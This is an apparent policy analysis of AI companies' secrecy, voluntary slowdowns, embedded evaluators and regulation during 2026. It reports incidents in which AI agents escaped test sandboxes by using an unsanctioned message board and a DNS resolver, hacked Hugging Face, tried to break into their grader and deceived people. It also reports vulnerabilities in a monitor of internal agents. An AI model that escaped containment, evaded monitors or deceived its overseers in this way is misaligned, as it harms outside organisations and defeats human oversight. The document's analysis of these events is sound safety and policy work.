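The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that its new work would be "nondisclosed-by-default", so researchers would need a reason to publish a result rather than a reason to withhold it. MIRI feared that its ideas about building safer AI might help others build more powerful AI. It also wanted its researchers to focus on understanding problems without having to explain their work to outsiders.

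Two years later, MIRI's leaders said that this research had largely failed and that they would no longer make it their main focus. Outsiders could learn little from the failure because most of the work was unpublished. MIRI later turned to policy and public campaigning, and in 2025 two of its leaders published a book calling for an international halt to superintelligence development.

Secrecy did not obviously cause the failure, since the problems were very hard and open research had not solved them either. MIRI was also far too small to lead the race, so its experience is evidence only about whether a group can do safety research in private. It kept its results private but lost the criticism and help that other researchers might have given.

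Safe Superintelligence is closer to the quiet path. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company with two colleagues in June 2024. They planned to release no product until they had built a safe superintelligence, and said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressure. Investors gave the company $1 billion within three months and valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, when it still had no product.

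A company can raise money without releasing products, at least if its founder is well known. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that his company had raised $3 billion. He argued that the money goes further than it seems, because his rivals spend much of their computing power on serving customers.

But the company lost one of its three founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta in the summer of 2025. Sutskever also told Patel that he was reconsidering the plan to go straight to superintelligence, because getting there might take a long time and people might need to see powerful AI before they took it seriously. He expected rival companies to become more cautious and cooperate more on safety as AI visibly became more powerful.

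His second reason counts against the quiet path as a whole. A project hides its progress so that rivals will not speed up, but if he is right, it also hides the evidence that might persuade them to slow down. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what rivals would see. A profitable new product would encourage them to race, but a model that attacked its developer's systems might not.

Safe Superintelligence has shown no sign of a lead over the largest companies, though a successful quiet project would not show one. Anthropic has instead chosen to raise money by selling shares to the public, and it stated in an amended filing for the sale that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Investors in such a sale are entitled to know about important risks, so a company that needs their money cannot stay completely quiet.

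### Unchecked use inside the company

The case for the quiet path depends on a model being safer while it stays inside the company. Customers cannot misuse it there, but its developer can still lose control of it. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. Amodei describes them as a swarm that attacked targets unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system grading it. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

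The public had a good chance of hearing about that incident because the victim was another company. If an agent damaged only its developer's systems, or quietly sabotaged the developer's safety research, the incident might never become public. METR and Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

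Secrecy makes such weaknesses harder to find. It also means that only the company's leaders, who have the most to gain from letting the model do more of the research, judge whether it is safe enough to do so.

Some laws now limit how much a company can keep to itself. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to regularly send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are not public, so the law gives the government some warning without informing rivals. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, but the law defines these mostly as events that kill or injure someone, so an escape like the one in July might not qualify.

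European law is less clear about internal use. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. In Britain, Onwurah asked the government in September what companies have to report after such an incident, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

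California's rules on internal use apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they leave out the kind of company best placed to follow the quiet path. A company that was funded by investors and sold nothing would not have to send the state any summaries, however powerful its unreleased model was.

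## What happened when AI companies called for a slowdown in 2026

In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American AI companies publicly agreed that development should slow down, and some of them delayed training or releases. This is the closest thing yet to a real trial of the cooperative path, but it has lasted only a few months, and most of the delays were short.

### From the July statement to Amodei's essay

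The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, in case the world needed one. It did not ask any company to slow down. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge matters if the race is a trust dilemma. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

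The attack on Hugging Face that month made the danger much more concrete. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and on 2 September *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some advanced training. A few days later Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, echoed the warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

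Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the essay came out at 10 a.m. US Eastern time, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI developer SpaceXAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Altman agreed with Amodei at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct but the details needed work. On the same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

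None of the three who replied said how much he was willing to slow down. Berkowitz thought it was not yet clear whether they even agreed on what "slow" meant.

### The three steps

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm this.

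Under Amodei's plan, each leading company would first take in embedded evaluators, outside assessors with much the same access as employees. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) adds that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and he asked governments to require it of the other companies.

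Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit for recursive self-improvement harder still. He argued that a country gives up little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", much as Cold War treaties capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

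He also said that democracies could slow down without China only by as much as American companies' lead. If they slowed by more, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. For example, if the lead is eight months and China keeps its present pace, American companies could stop for eight months or work at half speed for sixteen. Either option would delay their progress by eight months, and China would have caught up by the end.

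Amodei wanted an extra year or two, but public estimates of the American lead over China are all shorter than a year. By his reasoning, an agreement among American companies alone would not provide enough time. China would have to slow down too, or the lead would have to grow, which is one reason he wants to keep strict controls on chip exports. An American slowdown may provide a little more time than he suggests, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy if those models improved more slowly.

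### Washington's response

President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He claimed that others wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China, and said it would stay ahead. Amodei sees that lead as time that the United States can use to work on safety. As with the monopolistic path, the difficulty is that a government that wants to preserve its lead will not use it this way.

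That week Trump also met President Xi Jinping of China, and they agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, though it does not slow AI development. It would also give both governments some practice in exchanging information that neither can easily check, as any later agreement on speed would require them to do.

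Some members of Congress begged the Speaker of the House not to send members home before they had acted on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly promising restraint may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

On 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported that an antitrust suit accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

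Eight days after the suit, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter, an executive order of the same day directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for any AI. The Accord's commitments are voluntary and concern safety controls and audits. Amodei writes that the Accord also advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

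On 3 December the White House set dates for putting the Accord into practice. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for internal controls. Gan's model suggests that the Accord will not slow the race, since each company still chooses its own speed.

### What the companies gave up

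The companies' actions are better evidence than their words, because a chief executive gives up very little by agreeing with an essay. The table lists the main delays that OpenAI and Anthropic made public between August and November.

| Made public | Company | What it did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and a new model's hacking ability |
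| 2 September | Anthropic | Temporarily paused some advanced training | Attacks by rogue agents |
| 12 September | OpenAI | Ruled out a public share sale in 2026 | Too much safety work to do |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October | Poor results in alignment tests |
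| 30 November | Anthropic | Moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January | More time for security and alignment |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | To slow recursive self-improvement |

The August pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring models took roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running them, a rare published figure for the tax on capability that the formal models assume. The largest planned training run was still on hold at that point.

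The pause kept OpenAI's next model off the market only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that Astra was the company's first model able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI set stronger safeguards for the release, and GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September.

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes the incident that led to the September pause. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access was doing an information-search task. It found that it could reach a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. News accounts differ on how long it lasted. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after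 security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026) reports the company's statement that training resumed on 1 October.

Training therefore resumed 11 days after the incident and six days after the announcement. Any figure of 11 days for the pause must count from the incident, and the pause itself may have been a little shorter. When OpenAI announced the pause, Micah Carroll, who leads its preparations for recursive self-improvement, wrote that work with its most capable models "remains stopped", so at least some of that work had stopped before the announcement.

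OpenAI's pause applied only to internal work. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran as usual, so the company lost research time but kept its sales. OpenAI also said it would not restart the training run in which the agent had escaped, and would begin a new one with more alignment work. The same newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability after its own agents escaped during tests.

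OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. Even so, companies under competitive pressure might have released the faulty model and tried to fix it later.

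Four of the seven steps in the table were responses to problems with the company's own models. A developer has reasons to fix such problems whatever its rivals do, since an agent that attacks other organisations can lead to lawsuits and new laws. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop when it is worried enough. But much of the harm it avoided would have fallen on the company itself, so the pauses are not evidence that it will stop to protect everyone else.

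Anthropic's two steps of 30 November are better evidence of restraint, because no incident prompted them. Amodei said a delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of building a model, would help the company secure its model weights and improve alignment. He said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

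### Fourteen days or ninety

The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei suggested that a federal law set an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.

A wait of a given length slows progress more when each new model takes less time to build. If a company needs 60 days to build each generation and adds a 14-day wait, each generation takes 74 days, and the company's pace drops by about a fifth. The next table repeats this calculation for other cases, assuming the company makes no progress while it waits.

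| Time to build each generation | 14-day wait slows progress by | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 60 days | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |

A fixed wait slows a company more as its models take less time to build, which is the situation that worries Amodei. However quickly AI can build its successors, a 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year and a 60-day wait about six. A 14-day wait allows 26, which is hardly a limit.

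In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations would take AI beyond human control. Six of the 14-day waits in Anthropic's voluntary version would then add 84 days. Six of the 60- to 90-day waits in Amodei's proposal for law would add 12 to 18 months, which is within or close to the extra year or two he hopes for. The waits in his proposal for law are therefore about long enough for his aim, and the voluntary ones are much too short.

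Even these figures are probably too high, because during the wait researchers can keep working with older models and Anthropic may use a new model for safety research or security. If the company would have spent two weeks testing the model anyway, it may lose almost nothing by waiting.

The difference between a 14-day wait and one of 60 to 90 days gives a rough idea of how much longer Anthropic would wait if a law bound its rivals too. The difference is equally consistent with a trust dilemma and a prisoner's dilemma. The Straits Times attributes the shorter wait to investor pressure, while Amodei describes it as an experiment that the company may extend.

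### Whether rivals took advantage

Nobody has shown that a rival deliberately exploited one of these delays, but rivals gained ground simply by keeping to their existing plans. Companies keep their training schedules mostly secret, so outsiders would probably not know if one had brought a large training run forward when OpenAI paused.

The releases that followed do not show whether the pause affected the lead. Moonshot and Alibaba launched Kimi K3.1 Pro and Qwen4-Max within two months of OpenAI's September pause, but they must have begun both models well before it. Anthropic and OpenAI were still close together in November. Public measures of the lead are too rough to detect the effect of a two-week pause.

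Anthropic's six-week delay is a better test. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, a rival could use the six weeks to take a clear lead. But Anthropic announced the delay only on 30 November, and pretraining will not begin before January. The model will then take months to finish and test, so any effect on Anthropic's position would probably not be visible until well into 2027.

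There is little sign that one company's restraint led another to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both attributed their delays to their own incidents, test results or safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI's later proposal for shared rules reflects the concern that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and OpenAI says its own pause hurt it competitively.

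Chinese developers did not join the calls for a slowdown. No Chinese company signed the Accord, and Berkowitz wrote in September that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Amodei's plan leaves China until last, so their absence is to be expected at this stage. Without them, no developer has yet had good reason to believe that all its main rivals would hold back, so we cannot infer from the events of 2026 what a developer would do if it had such a reason.

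Companies did copy each other on embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to them on 12 September, and within days Altman called them a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. METR examined Anthropic's research that autumn. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was starting with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Amodei thinks companies copy such practices because they compete for employees. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he says, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It seems to work for a practice that requires a company to give up some money and privacy, but it may not work for a slowdown, which could make the company lose its place in the race.

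### The barriers to going further

American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because their customers then pay more or get a worse product. The plaintiffs in the antitrust suit view a slowdown as this kind of agreement. A company that slows down for its own reasons faces much less legal risk than several that slow down together.

On the cooperative path, a stronger agreement to slow down may look more like an illegal one, because the features that would make a slowdown last are also those of a cartel. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep to a safe pace because each would race if the other did. Cartel members use the same kind of threat to keep prices high, and they also need to watch each other for cheating.

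Altman said that OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption before it worked on safety, which is true of anything a company does by itself. Amodei thinks some forms of coordination will need the government's support. A law that set the same limit for every company would avoid the difficulty, since companies that obey a law have not made an agreement with each other. In November he proposed that federal law include:

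- risk assessments
- testing and audits
- embedded evaluators
- a speed limit to prevent AI systems from building their successors without human involvement
- measures to pace the frontier as a whole

Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, which makes such a law more likely, but Trump would still have to sign it.

Verification is a separate problem. An evaluator who works inside a company can see whether it follows its safety rules, but rivals deciding whether to slow down also need to know how fast the company is moving. OpenAI's published arrangements for assessors are mainly about safety. They provide a secure workspace on site and cover disputes, conflicts of interest and how long assessors must wait before they publish. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

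OpenAI has taken a small step towards a shared measure of speed by publishing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, has changed over time. It suggests using perplexity with other tests to decide when a model has reached an agreed threshold. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should be or what would count as passing.

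In September, OpenAI had made a similar suggestion for individual training runs. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before they continue it. The company calls full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, an aspiration. If rivals documented their runs in the same way, evaluators could compare what each company had done before it went ahead. But a company could meet the requirement without slowing down if it assigned enough people to the paperwork.

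Investors are another source of pressure. Shares in AI companies fell in the days after Amodei's September essay. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5 per cent of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown might hurt the whole economy. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, and the price later dipped below that.

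Yet the shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning when Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. This suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster, although one morning's trading is weak evidence and they may have been reacting to something else. They might react very differently to a delay of a year, or to news that a competitor had pulled ahead.

Martin thinks the companies see the situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. In this report's terms, that is closer to a trust dilemma. Better verification could help a great deal if the companies lack assurance, but if each would still race with that assurance, they need a law with penalties.

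### The critics and the companies' replies

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Amodei is offering far too little. He compares the companies to a driver in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, who should stop rather than just slow down. He says a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whether or not its rivals do the same. He supports a proposal called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), which critics and supporters of the companies argued about in November.

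Amodei replies that halting AI development is "infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and that people would lose its benefits, and he believes developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Häggström's principle is strongest if one company's halt would substantially delay the whole field. If rivals would carry on almost as fast, a halt would gain little time, though the public might take the warning more seriously. The dispute over stopping alone therefore depends partly on how rivals would respond, which nobody has tested with a pause longer than a few weeks. But Häggström's arithmetic about the 14-day wait is hard to rebut, and it doesn't depend on supporting a complete halt.

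Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects on different grounds. He argues that to lead a race to the top in safety, Anthropic also races to build more capable AI, which pushes its rivals to go faster. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate", so he does not think the trade-off is worthwhile. Amodei admits there is a tension, since a leading company has more influence over the others but also speeds up the field. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it has sometimes done so, but not always.

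David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, suspected the companies of seeking regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to suit themselves. On the night of 12 September he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Refusing, he wrote, would show that their call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up.

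The companies have partly answered him by his own test, since both delayed some work before any law required it, though neither slowed down by much. Amodei also opposes two things that an industry trying to capture its regulator would probably want. He does not want federal law to stop states from passing stricter safety rules in most areas, and he does not want compliance with the law to protect companies from being sued. The suspicion is still reasonable in one respect, because rich companies can afford audits and embedded evaluators more easily than small ones can. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would therefore be more convincing than rules for everyone.

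Others see ordinary commercial motives. Siddiqui points out that while Altman was discussing a pause, OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that badly needs chips to serve its customers gives up less by training more slowly. Altman could reply that OpenAI postponed its share sale, which many investors were eager for, and shelved a model it could have sold. Both motives could be at work. A slowdown that also suits a company's business is more likely to last than one that depends on conscience, but it may end when the company gets more chips.

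Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, objects that the wrong people are in charge. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and under the law he proposes, a public agency could lengthen the waiting period without a company's consent. For now, though, the companies decide how long to pause and when it is safe to resume. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October after testing its new defences by having its own AI agents try to break out, and it told the public three weeks later.
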